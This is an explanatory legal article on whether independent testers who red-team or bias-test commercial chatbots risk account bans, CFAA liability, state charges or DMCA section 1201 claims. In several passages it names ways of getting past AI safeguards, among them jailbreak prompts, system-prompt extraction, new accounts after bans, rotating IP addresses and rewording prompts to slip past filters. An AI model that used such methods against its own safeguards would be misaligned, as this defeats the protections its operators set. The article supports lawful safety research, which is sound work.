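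Companies often did not tell applicants to their researcher access programs that they had been rejected. The researchers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

Company terms now mention testing more openly, but companies still decide who may do it. Google's general terms allow jailbreaking only within its own programs. Its separate generative AI policy allows for exceptions for scientific or educational purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described these exceptions as covering certain journalistic and academic uses. But the policy says only that Google "may" make exceptions, so a reporter can't count on one before starting a test.

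A company's research program may do little to protect a red-teamer. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, successful applicants usually get $1,000 in API credits but no exemption from the usage policy, even for red-teaming. Anthropic takes action whenever an organization's prompts reach the company's thresholds for violations. Researchers who need an exemption can apply to Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. Those already collaborating closely with an Anthropic employee can instead ask that person to start an internal approval process.

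The first route favors people with connections, a complaint Longpre and colleagues had made about OpenAI's program. The bounty, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, is open to more people but focuses narrowly on universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably defeat the guardrails whatever the request. It would be of little use to someone studying how Claude treats dialect speakers or how it responds to a teenager over a long conversation.

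In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic and Google now offer one too. Testers can appeal a ban, but nothing in the companies' terms commits them to restoring an account on the grounds that the violations were research.

### Suspensions and accusations

Companies look for violations automatically and often cannot tell why someone sent a prompt. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes the use of automated systems and human reviewers. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and can restrict a user's whole Google account for repeated ones. A reporter who tests Gemini from a personal account could therefore put email and stored documents at risk.

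The best-documented bans concern copyright. The artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce close copies of protected images. According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's accounts without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so his costs soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. Southen co-wrote their paper, so this is partly a first-hand account by an interested party.

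Midjourney also changed its terms. By December 2023 they included a warning that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." The clause does not mention research, although Longpre and colleagues present it as a penalty for research like Southen's. It could apply just as easily to an ordinary user who sold copies of film stills. It would threaten a tester mainly if the images infringed copyright and the copyright owner then sued Midjourney.

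Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public-interest research, but withheld the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check what those researchers did or whether the companies had another reason to act. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because of suspensions.

OpenAI has gone beyond banning users only by making allegations in court. The New York Times sued the company for copyright infringement in December 2023 and submitted examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products. It said the Times had used deceptive prompts that violated its terms of use and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the examples. The Times replied that it had simply used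 the product to look for evidence of copying.

Longpre and colleagues cite this as a sign that the legal risk to AI researchers is real. It is a limited one, because OpenAI used the accusation to defend itself and was not asking the newspaper for damages. The judge allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead in April 2025. Part of OpenAI's complaint was also a fair point about measurement, since a result that takes tens of thousands of attempts is weak evidence of what ordinary readers see. But that has little to do with hacking in the usual sense. (Whether breaking a company's terms can amount to a computer crime is a separate legal question.)

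### What a breach can cost

The most likely penalty is losing the account. OpenAI may suspend or delete an account if it determines that the user broke its rules or that the use could harm the company. Anthropic may end a user's access without notice if it believes the user breached its terms. It gives no refund in that case and may delete the data associated with the account. A tester who has not saved the conversations elsewhere could lose the evidence.

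Suing for money would be harder for the company. California law governs both contracts and generally requires a company to prove what loss the breach caused. A paying subscriber who sends a few thousand prompts costs the company little in computing. The company might claim for the time its staff spent investigating. It might also claim for customers who left after reading the results, but it would then have to show that they left because of the breach and not because of the fault the tester had found.

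The contracts shift some risk to the tester. Both companies cap their liability to a user at $100 or the user's recent payments, whichever is greater, but neither sets a similar cap on the user's liability. Users of Claude also agree to cover Anthropic's losses and reasonable legal fees arising from a breach. OpenAI asks only businesses and organizations to cover its costs, and only for claims brought by third parties. This requirement would probably apply to a newsroom or university but not to a volunteer testing alone.

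A company that mainly wants the testing to stop can ask for an injunction, a court order that forbids further use. Anyone who disobeys one risks fines or jail for contempt of court. OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account, but it keeps the right to ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse." Anthropic has users agree that breaking its rules on use would cause irreparable harm. They also agree not to oppose an injunction or require Anthropic to prove actual damage to get one. Federal courts often find such a clause insufficient by itself, so a judge could still ask what harm the testing did.

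### Would a court enforce these clauses?

No court appears to have decided whether an AI company can enforce a ban on safety testing against an independent tester. A tester who was sued would have several arguments, some much stronger than others.

One argument is that the tester never agreed to the terms. This seldom works for people who clicked to accept them when they opened an account. It is more plausible when a product works without an account and the link to the terms is easy to miss. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the federal appeals court that covers California held that terms linked at the bottom of a web page did not bind a customer who had no other notice of them.

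Unclear wording is a better defense for some tests. If the ordinary rules of interpretation leave a contract's meaning uncertain, California courts read it against the party that wrote it. A researcher who ran a paired test could argue that measuring bias is "model evaluation," which OpenAI permits, and not "safety testing." This argument gets some support from OpenAI's publication policy, quoted by Longpre and colleagues, in which the company wants outsiders to examine "safety or bias problems in our models." That wording treats safety and bias as different things. The argument would not help someone who used jailbreak prompts, because the ban on circumventing safeguards is clear enough.

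California courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, one that is unfair both in how the company obtained agreement and in what it requires. Users can't negotiate these contracts, which helps them show the first kind of unfairness. The second is difficult to show for a rule against defeating safety measures, because the rule has an obvious legitimate purpose. Anthropic's term requiring users to waive objections to an injunction in advance looks more vulnerable, because users give up their defenses before anyone knows what the dispute will be about.

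Public policy is a stronger argument when a company tries to punish publication. Anthropic forbids using its services in ways it reasonably believes expose it to "reputational harms," which an accurate report of a serious failure could cause. Two statutes limit the use of such a clause to silence customers. The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or assessments of a product's performance. California Civil Code section 1670.8 bars businesses from making consumers give up the right to comment on them. Neither law clearly protects the methods a tester used to get the results. The federal act also refers to individuals, so its protection is less certain for a university or advocacy group.

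The First Amendment is probably the weakest defense. It restrains the government, not private companies, and the Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that it did not protect newspapers from a lawsuit for breaking a promise of confidentiality to a source.

Even the good arguments matter only if the dispute reaches a judge or arbitrator. A company can close an account without first proving anything, and few testers would spend months on a legal claim to recover a subscription.

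### How much research do the terms deter?

Companies have good reasons for some of these restrictions. Someone testing whether a chatbot will explain how to hide an eating disorder sends the same message as someone who wants to hide one. If companies exempted anyone who claimed to be a researcher, people with worse motives would make the same claim. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty with their own proposal to protect researchers' accounts is telling the two groups apart without notable cost. Checking applicants takes staff time, and Anthropic reports that its program sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week.

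These reasons justify watching for dangerous prompts and checking who sends them. They are much less convincing when applied to a test that compares answers to harmless questions asked under different names, and they don't explain a ban on conduct that damages a company's reputation.

The evidence that the terms deter research is suggestive but thin. Longpre et al. drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Some researchers reported waiting to see what happened to others before starting. Others chose milder attacks over more offensive ones, or text over images, and some shared findings only with close contacts because they weren't sure what they could safely publish. The paper calls this sample imperfect because it includes only people who went ahead with safety research. It could understate the problem, since it leaves out anyone the terms deterred completely. It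 could also overstate the problem, since the people describing it were campaigning for a remedy.

Much of the later discussion repeats this evidence. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published a summary by some of the same researchers, alongside an open letter calling for protection. Stanford HAI based its 2025 policy brief on the same study. The letter is evidence that its signers consider the problem serious, but not of how many projects they abandoned.

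Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X because they feared that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue. The fear had some basis, since X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate that summer, although a judge dismissed the case in 2024. This is only an indirect warning for people who test AI systems. None of the AI cases that Longpre and colleagues describe involved a company suing a tester.

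The terms also haven't stopped outside testing. Researchers have published many studies of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini since 2024, including some that plainly used jailbreak prompts, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate has tested ChatGPT repeatedly while posing as children. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But published studies don't include the projects that researchers decided not to start, and even when enforcement is lax, a researcher who depends on the same account for other work still has reason to worry about losing it.

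The effect is easier to see in researchers' choice of models. Longpre and colleagues found the research concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama, partly because anyone could download Llama and test it without an account that Meta might close. The Llama 2 license still allowed Meta to end the rights of a user who brought an intellectual-property suit over the model's output. Meta now also offers models through an API, under terms that it last updated on August 5, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Researchers who limit themselves to downloadable models can still learn how jailbreaks and automated judges work, but they learn much less about the filters, account settings and parental alerts of the products that most people use.

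## Is probing a chatbot computer hacking under federal law?

A tester who breaks a chatbot's terms of service can lose their account. Whether they have also committed a computer crime depends mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the anti-hacking law that Congress first passed in 1984. No court appears to have decided whether sending a jailbreak prompt violates the CFAA. Rulings on other technologies suggest that it usually doesn't when the tester has a valid account, but they provide much less protection for someone who returns after a ban or accesses other people's data.

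### What the CFAA prohibits

The provision that matters most to testers, section 1030(a)(2)(C), applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and obtains information by doing so. The first phrase describes outsiders who have no right to use the computer, and the second describes people who are allowed to use it but obtain information in it that they aren't entitled to. The law covers practically every computer connected to the internet, including the servers that run a chatbot. Looking at information is probably enough to "obtain" it.

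Prosecutors have to prove that a person meant to access the computer, but not that they meant harm. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024), an analysis of attacks on language models, concludes that good intentions would not protect a tester who had no authorization.

A first offense under this provision normally carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, or to further another crime or a civil wrong, or if the information obtained was worth more than $5,000. Other parts of the CFAA carry heavier penalties, up to life imprisonment for intentionally damaging a computer if someone dies as a result, according to the Congressional Research Service.

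Companies can also sue under the CFAA for compensation and an injunction. They usually have to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The statute defines loss as reasonable costs, such as those of responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, along with revenue lost because service was interrupted.

### How courts have interpreted the two phrases

Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about what counts as exceeding authorized access. Some held that breaking a rule about how to use a computer, such as an employer's policy, was enough. Others required getting past a technical barrier. Under the broader view, almost any breach of a chatbot's usage policy could have been a crime.

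*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned a company that let people manage several social media accounts in one place. With its users' permission, Power accessed their Facebook accounts and sent messages promoting itself. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that Power's access was unauthorized from the time it received the letter, even though the users still consented. The court also held that violating a website's terms of use does not alone violate the CFAA.

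The case closest to bias testing is *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Researchers wanted to find out whether housing and job websites discriminated by race or gender. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) describes their plan to create fictitious profiles, use them to search for homes and apply for jobs, and compare the results. The sites' terms prohibited false information and fake accounts, so the researchers sued the government in 2016, before starting the tests, to challenge the law they feared prosecutors would use against them. One of the researchers, Alan Mislove, later wrote about the DEF CON exercise for the White House.

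A federal district court in Washington, DC held that the plan would not violate the CFAA. Anyone could open an account on these sites, and a person who registers with false details still signs in with a genuine username and password, not stolen ones. The judge warned that if breaking a site's terms were a crime, every website could write its own criminal law. The court dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution under the statute. Other courts don't have to follow this decision, but it protects almost exactly the kind of paired test that civil rights groups have long run offline.

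The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to search a law-enforcement database in what turned out to be an FBI sting. The department allowed Van Buren to use the database only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that Van Buren had not exceeded authorized access, because the login gave access to those records.

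The Court described its test as "gates-up-or-down." A person either can or cannot get into a computer system, and the same is true of particular areas within it, such as files, folders or databases. Someone who goes through an open gate for a forbidden purpose does not violate this part of the CFAA. But in a footnote the Court declined to decide whether contracts and policies can count as gates or only technical barriers can. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing looks more like the rule Van Buren broke than like a closed gate, since it limits what people may do with a product they are allowed to use. A company could still argue that its contract closes the gate to testers entirely.

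The following year, the Ninth Circuit applied the test to public web pages in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. The data company hiQ automatically collected public LinkedIn profiles and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court concluded, at an early stage of the case, that this was probably not access "without authorization," because pages that anyone can view have no gate. But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles, and in December 2022 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

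Chatbots that require an account are more like Facebook than like LinkedIn's public pages, so the *hiQ* ruling is more useful to someone testing a chatbot that anyone can use without signing in.

### When software does the clicking

Many testers now use AI agents or scripts to send their prompts, so it matters whom the law treats as accessing the computer. The Ninth Circuit addressed this on August 4, 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon at a user's request. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

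Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would let Amazon identify and block it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in March 2026 a district judge relied on *Power Ventures* to order Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected.

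The Ninth Circuit threw out that order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," so the person using the browser, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. The court also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users of such tools criminals, and it invoked the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place in September.

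The ruling helps people who build testing tools more than those who run them. A university group that publishes a browser extension for sending paired prompts is in a position like Perplexity's, as long as each volunteer's computer contacts the chatbot. A tester who runs an automated attacker is in the position of Comet's user, and can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the software wrote the prompts. If a toolmaker's own servers contacted the chatbot directly, the toolmaker might be responsible too.

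The court did not settle what happens to users who ignore a website's objections. It said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate users' access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision but noted that it did not overturn *Power Ventures*. In comments on the article, law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against the users themselves.

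### Four testers

A tester who sends forbidden prompts from a valid account is using a text box that the company has opened to users. The legal question is whether the model, its hidden instructions or the answers its filters block are separate "areas" that remain closed to the tester.

Albert and colleagues find support for two answers in *Van Buren*. In some passages, the Supreme Court described exceeding authorized access as entering a forbidden part of a computer. On that reading, a tester who only types into the permitted box has not entered anywhere new. Albert and colleagues compare this tester to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret. In other passages, the Court described obtaining information located in areas that are off limits. On that reading, a tester might break the law just by getting the information, even through the permitted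 box, and a safety filter might count as a closed gate. Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it "a stretch" to treat such prompts as hacking, because the user doesn't steal a password or break through any code, but only asks a question that the model answers against its creator's wishes.

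The skeptical view fits the outcome of *Van Buren* better, since Van Buren also used a working login to get information in a way the rules forbade. Much harmful output is also not "located" anywhere before the tester asks for it, because a chatbot composes something like a dangerous diet plan in response to the prompt. The case for liability is stronger when a prompt extracts something the company stores and deliberately withholds, such as a system prompt or private training data. It is weakest for an ordinary paired test, in which the tester sends harmless résumés and doesn't try to get around a filter.

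Testers who send a very large number of prompts face a separate risk. Another part of the CFAA prohibits knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and by doing so intentionally damaging a computer. Damage includes making a system less available to others. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a federal appeals court allowed such a claim against a union whose calls and emails had disrupted a company's communications. Testers could be sued on similar grounds if they deliberately slowed a chatbot for other customers, or corrupted it so that it gave other people false or biased answers. The claim would probably fail if the harmful answer appeared only in the tester's own conversation, because courts generally do not treat disclosing information as damage.

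Free speech is a possible defense. Albert and colleagues think a damage claim based on a prompt in plain English would probably not survive a First Amendment challenge, so a court might read the statute narrowly to avoid the conflict. But they warn that a court could treat a prompt as a functional instruction, like computer code, which gets weaker protection.

A company that sued would also have to prove its losses. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit counted the hours Facebook's employees spent investigating and responding as a loss. The Supreme Court later said in *Van Buren* that the CFAA's definition of loss focuses on technological harms, such as corrupted files. In 2024, a judge dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate partly because the cost of X's internal investigation was not a technological harm. X has appealed. If other courts take the same approach,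 an AI company will struggle to show $5,000 in losses from a few thousand prompts that its servers handled normally.

*Power Ventures* is the main legal risk for a tester who returns after a ban. Someone who receives a letter forbidding any further use of a chatbot and then opens a new account with a different email address has done roughly what Power did when it switched IP addresses.

The answer is less clear if the company only suspends an account automatically. It may close that account without telling the owner never to come back, and it may still let anyone else register. But the more steps a company takes to keep a particular person out, the harder it is for that person to claim a misunderstanding. Even Midjourney, which blocked Reid Southen's credit cards, does not appear to have brought a CFAA claim.

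In the Perplexity case, the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the Ninth Circuit not to make liability depend on a cease-and-desist letter. They argued that a company could use such a letter to turn unwelcome research into a crime, and noted that Meta had threatened legal action against New York University's Ad Observatory, whose volunteers shared the political ads that Facebook showed them. The court ruled for Perplexity because it found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not need to limit the effect of such letters. That reasoning does not help a banned tester, who does access the chatbot.

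An adult who registers as an invented 13-year-old probably does not violate the CFAA, if courts follow *Sandvig*. The account may break the terms of service, but its username and password are genuine and the company offers accounts to the public. The remaining doubt comes from the footnote in *Van Buren*, which a company could cite to argue that its requirement for accurate registration details is itself a gate. That argument would not apply to an adult who registers truthfully and claims to be 13 only in conversation.

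The risk is greater if the false identity gets the tester into something the company restricts to certain people. For example, a tester might use forged credentials to enter a program for approved researchers, or borrow a real teenager's password after the company has banned the tester. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man whose associates had used a current employee's login to get into their former employer's database. The court stressed that the employer had already revoked their own access.

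**A tester reaches other users' data.** This carries the most legal risk of the four situations. Another customer's saved conversations are behind that customer's login, and they closely resemble the off-limits files and folders the Supreme Court described. The tester's own valid account does not authorize access to them.

Albert and colleagues note that researchers often compare prompt attacks to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form to make a site return records it should keep private. The law professor Orin Kerr (2016) considers SQL injection unauthorized access. A tester who gets private records from a chatbot could still argue that it returned them through a text box the tester was allowed to use, but a court is less likely to accept this when the records belong to someone else's account.

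Intent is important. A tester who sees a stranger's messages by accident has not intentionally accessed them, but one who repeats the prompt to see more probably has. The law is less clear when a model repeats personal details from its training data, like the real phone numbers that Perez and colleagues' chatbot gave out in 2022. The tester has not opened anyone's account, and the company may not have known that the model had memorized the details.

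### The Justice Department's policy

Federal prosecutors can choose which of these cases to bring. The Department of Justice's May 2022 policy on good-faith security research shields people from federal charges if they meet three conditions. The person must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith. The work must be designed to avoid harming individuals or the public. And the person must use the results primarily to improve the safety or security of the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or of their users.

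A researcher who finds that a chatbot leaks private conversations easily fits this definition. Someone who finds that it recommends lower salaries to women may meet the second and third conditions, but probably not the first unless prosecutors consider discrimination a security flaw. Jailbreak testing is an intermediate case, because it defeats a protective measure even if the result is only an offensive joke. The word "solely" could also be a problem for reporters, who test products partly to get a story.

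HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting software flaws, pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research," according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The department used a broader description of AI research in a 2024 letter to the Copyright Office, but the letter concerned copyright law and did not change the charging policy.

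People who test for bias may benefit more from another part of the policy, which says prosecutors should not bring charges merely because someone broke the terms of a service open to the public. The 2022 announcement gave fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites as an example, which almost exactly describes the research in *Sandvig*. The full policy, the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, also generally allows charges of exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration, and not just a contract, divides the computer into permitted and forbidden areas. For federal prosecutors, this largely answers the question that the Supreme Court left open.

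The policy offers much less protection after a ban. If a company has clearly revoked a person's permission in writing, and the person has received and understood the notice, the department treats any later access as unauthorized. A bias tester who ignores such a notice could therefore lose the policy's protection for breaches of contract and not qualify for its protection for security research.

Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy also does not affect civil CFAA claims. It does not bind state prosecutors either. The policy was still in the department's manual for prosecutors in May 2026, but the department can change it at any time without asking Congress.

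### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and other criminal laws against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization." It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully and then use the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

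The order does not make any new conduct illegal. If a tester's prompts don't violate the CFAA, having a model write them doesn't either. But the order affects which suspected violations get attention, and AI red-teaming nearly always involves AI as the tool, the target or both. An automated attacker that gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's records would closely match the description in Section 4, whatever its operator's motives.

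Section 4 has no exception for researchers and sets no deadline for guidance on how prosecutors should apply it, although other sections give agencies 30 or 60 days to act. On the day the order was signed, Cohen wrote in *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order* that it would matter whether enforcement guidance included clear safe harbors for legitimate research. As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have published any such guidance.

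The order did not repeal the 2022 policy, so prosecutors can follow both by pursuing illegal intrusions and leaving good-faith security researchers alone. This gives little reassurance to testers whose work may not count as security research. Their main protection is still the narrow reading of the CFAA in *Van Buren*, which an executive order can't change. In an analysis of the order, Ropes & Gray notes that *Van Buren* could complicate prosecutions of people over what their AI agents do.

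### State computer-crime laws

All fifty states have their own criminal laws against unauthorized access to computers, as Kerr noted in 2016. Their wording varies, and a tester may have to consider the laws of both the tester's state and the company's home state.

California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act is the most important state law for AI testing because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. It is broader than the CFAA in some respects. It punishes people who knowingly access a computer and take or use data "without permission," and a company can sue over any damage or loss, without meeting the CFAA's $5,000 minimum. The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's claim under this law too, because the law also focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. As with the federal claim, that reasoning protects the maker of a tool but does not settle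 how the law applies to its users.

State officials have threatened to use these laws against journalists. In October 2021, the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* reported that a Missouri government website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers in the code that any visitor's browser receives. The newspaper had told the state about the flaw and waited for a fix before publishing. Governor Mike Parson called the reporter a hacker and referred the matter for prosecution. The local prosecutor announced about four months later that there would be no charges.

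## Does copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks apply?

The CFAA protects computers from intruders, while section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects the technical locks on copyrighted works. Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 mainly out of concern about pirated films and music. But copyright also covers most software, and chatbots are made of software. Because a filter that blocks certain prompts somewhat resembles a lock, testers worried that a jailbreak prompt might violate section 1201 too. In October 2024 the Copyright Office concluded that it probably doesn't, but that conclusion doesn't bind courts and covers only the methods that researchers had described to the Office.

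### What counts as bypassing a lock

Section 1201(a)(1) makes it illegal to "circumvent" a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out the statute's definitions of both terms. Circumventing means unscrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to apply information (such as a password), a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work.

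The ban can apply even if the lock is weak. In 2000, a federal court in New York held that the encryption on DVDs was still an effective control even though people had already cracked it.

A company that sues under section 1201 can ask for a fixed award of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and it does not have to prove the $5,000 in losses that the CFAA usually requires. If a court counted every prompt in a 4,000-prompt test as a separate act, the minimum award would be $800,000. A judge can reduce the award for someone who had no reason to know the act was illegal. Criminal penalties, up to five years in prison for a first offense, apply only to people who break the law willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

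Fair use, the rule that lets people copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism and research, may not excuse bypassing a digital lock, because it is a defense to copyright infringement and circumvention is a separate violation. The Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that a person can violate section 1201(a) without infringing anyone's copyright. Another federal appeals court had required some connection to infringement in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004). Most of the leading AI companies are in California, where the Ninth Circuit's stricter reading applies.

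### Exemptions that last three years

Section 1201 has some permanent exceptions. The one for security testing requires permission from the computer's owner or operator, which an independent tester of a commercial chatbot usually lacks.

Congress also lets the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions from the ban every three years for particular kinds of works. The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office and first consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Librarian granted two exemptions in the first round, in 2000. By 2024 the Register was recommending more than two dozen, for purposes as varied as tractor repair and documentary films.

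People who want an exemption must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the locks protect copyrighted works, that their intended use is probably not infringement, and that the ban itself is hindering that use or probably will within three years. The Register does not give petitioners the benefit of the doubt on whether a use is fair, and speculation or "mere inconveniences" are not enough. The Register also weighs the effects on research, teaching and news reporting against any harm to the market for the works.

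Even if a petition succeeds, the exemption does not excuse testers from contracts or other laws, so a tester who qualifies could still lose an account or face a CFAA claim. The exemption also covers only the act of circumvention. Separate parts of section 1201 ban distributing tools designed mainly for circumvention, and the Librarian cannot lift those bans.

One existing exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs. Its definition of that research nearly matches the one in the Justice Department's CFAA policy, so it too may leave out bias testing. The exemption also requires the researcher to work on a lawfully acquired device or with permission from the computer's owner or operator. Someone who buys a smart speaker and breaks its software lock to look for an eavesdropping flaw meets this condition, but someone who tests ChatGPT on OpenAI's servers without permission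 does not.

### The petition and its opponents

The Office opened its ninth round in June 2023. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases." By October the Office had sorted the petitions for nine new exemptions into seven classes for public comment, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023). Weiss's petition, which became Class 4, proposed no wording for the regulation. He did not file evidence in the first round of comments or speak at the hearing.

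HackerOne, the policy firm OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council (a security-industry group run by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy) supported the request but asked for a broader exemption that would also cover other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The Council and OpenPolicy also wanted the exemption to cover AI systems that do not generate text or images. A group of academics including Shayne Longpre suggested calling the work "trustworthiness" research, a broader and more familiar term than the Council's original "alignment" research.

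These supporters identified account requirements, rate limits (caps on how many requests a user can send in a given time) and guardrails as barriers. They described researchers who opened new accounts after bans, spread out their requests or reworded prompts to get past filters. The supporters argued that the threat of section 1201 liability, on top of losing an account, discouraged such work.

The opponents mostly represented the entertainment and software industries. None of the companies whose chatbots researchers wanted to test filed an objection under its own name. Two groups that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared the exemption would let people break that protection on any player with an AI feature. ACT, a trade association for app developers, called the proposal too broad and said policymakers should settle questions about AI first. Joint Creators, which represented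 copyright owners, objected that supporters had not identified any lock that researchers needed to break.

Joint Creators' lawyer, Steven Englund, raised the most damaging objection at the hearing on April 17, 2024. According to the Office's recommendation, he argued that if fear of violating a service's terms was stopping projects, "nothing else is going to matter," because the Office could not protect anyone from contract claims. The transcript, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024), shows that Longpre and HackerOne's Ilona Cohen were also on the panel.

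The supporters had backing from government officials. Two days before the hearing, the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Office about the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. Senator Mark Warner sent a similar letter in May. In September, NTIA, which the Register must consult, went further. Its letter to the Register, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), supported an exemption modeled on the one for security research. NTIA wanted to leave out the requirement for a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, because most of the research in question was unauthorized.

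The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption on October 18, 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office published the Librarian's final rule ten days later.

### What the Register decided about each technique

Perlmutter narrowed the question to research done without permission on generative AI that companies run on their own servers. Supporters had given no examples of section 1201 blocking research on other kinds of AI or on devices that researchers owned.

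| Technique | Does it violate section 1201? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacking a login** | It could | A login is a standard access control, and a backdoor attack gets around it |
| **Opening a new account with valid credentials** | No, according to most district courts | The tester satisfies the login instead of bypassing it |
| **Waiting out a rate limit** | Probably not | The tester is staying within the limit |
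| **Rotating IP addresses** | Probably not, though the evidence was thin | A block that leaves other routes open does not effectively control access |
| **Using jailbreak prompts** | Probably not | Guardrails do not require a key, and the system processes the prompt like any other |
| **Fine-tuning a model** | Probably not | Safety training is unlikely to count as an access control, and harmless fine-tuning can also weaken it |

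Perlmutter's view of new accounts rests on a line of cases about borrowed and misused passwords. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a company allegedly used someone else's password to enter a competitor's online service. A federal court in New York held that this was not circumvention, because the company had entered a valid password and so had not bypassed the login. A tester who returns after a ban with a new email address and payment card has a better argument, since the company issued the new credentials to that person. However, not every court agrees with *I.M.S.* Another federal court, in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010), let a section 1201 claim over unauthorized passwords go ahead. That court was in Northern California, where OpenAI, Anthropic or Google might well choose to sue. (A tester who returns after a ban may also have a CFAA problem, whatever section 1201 allows.)

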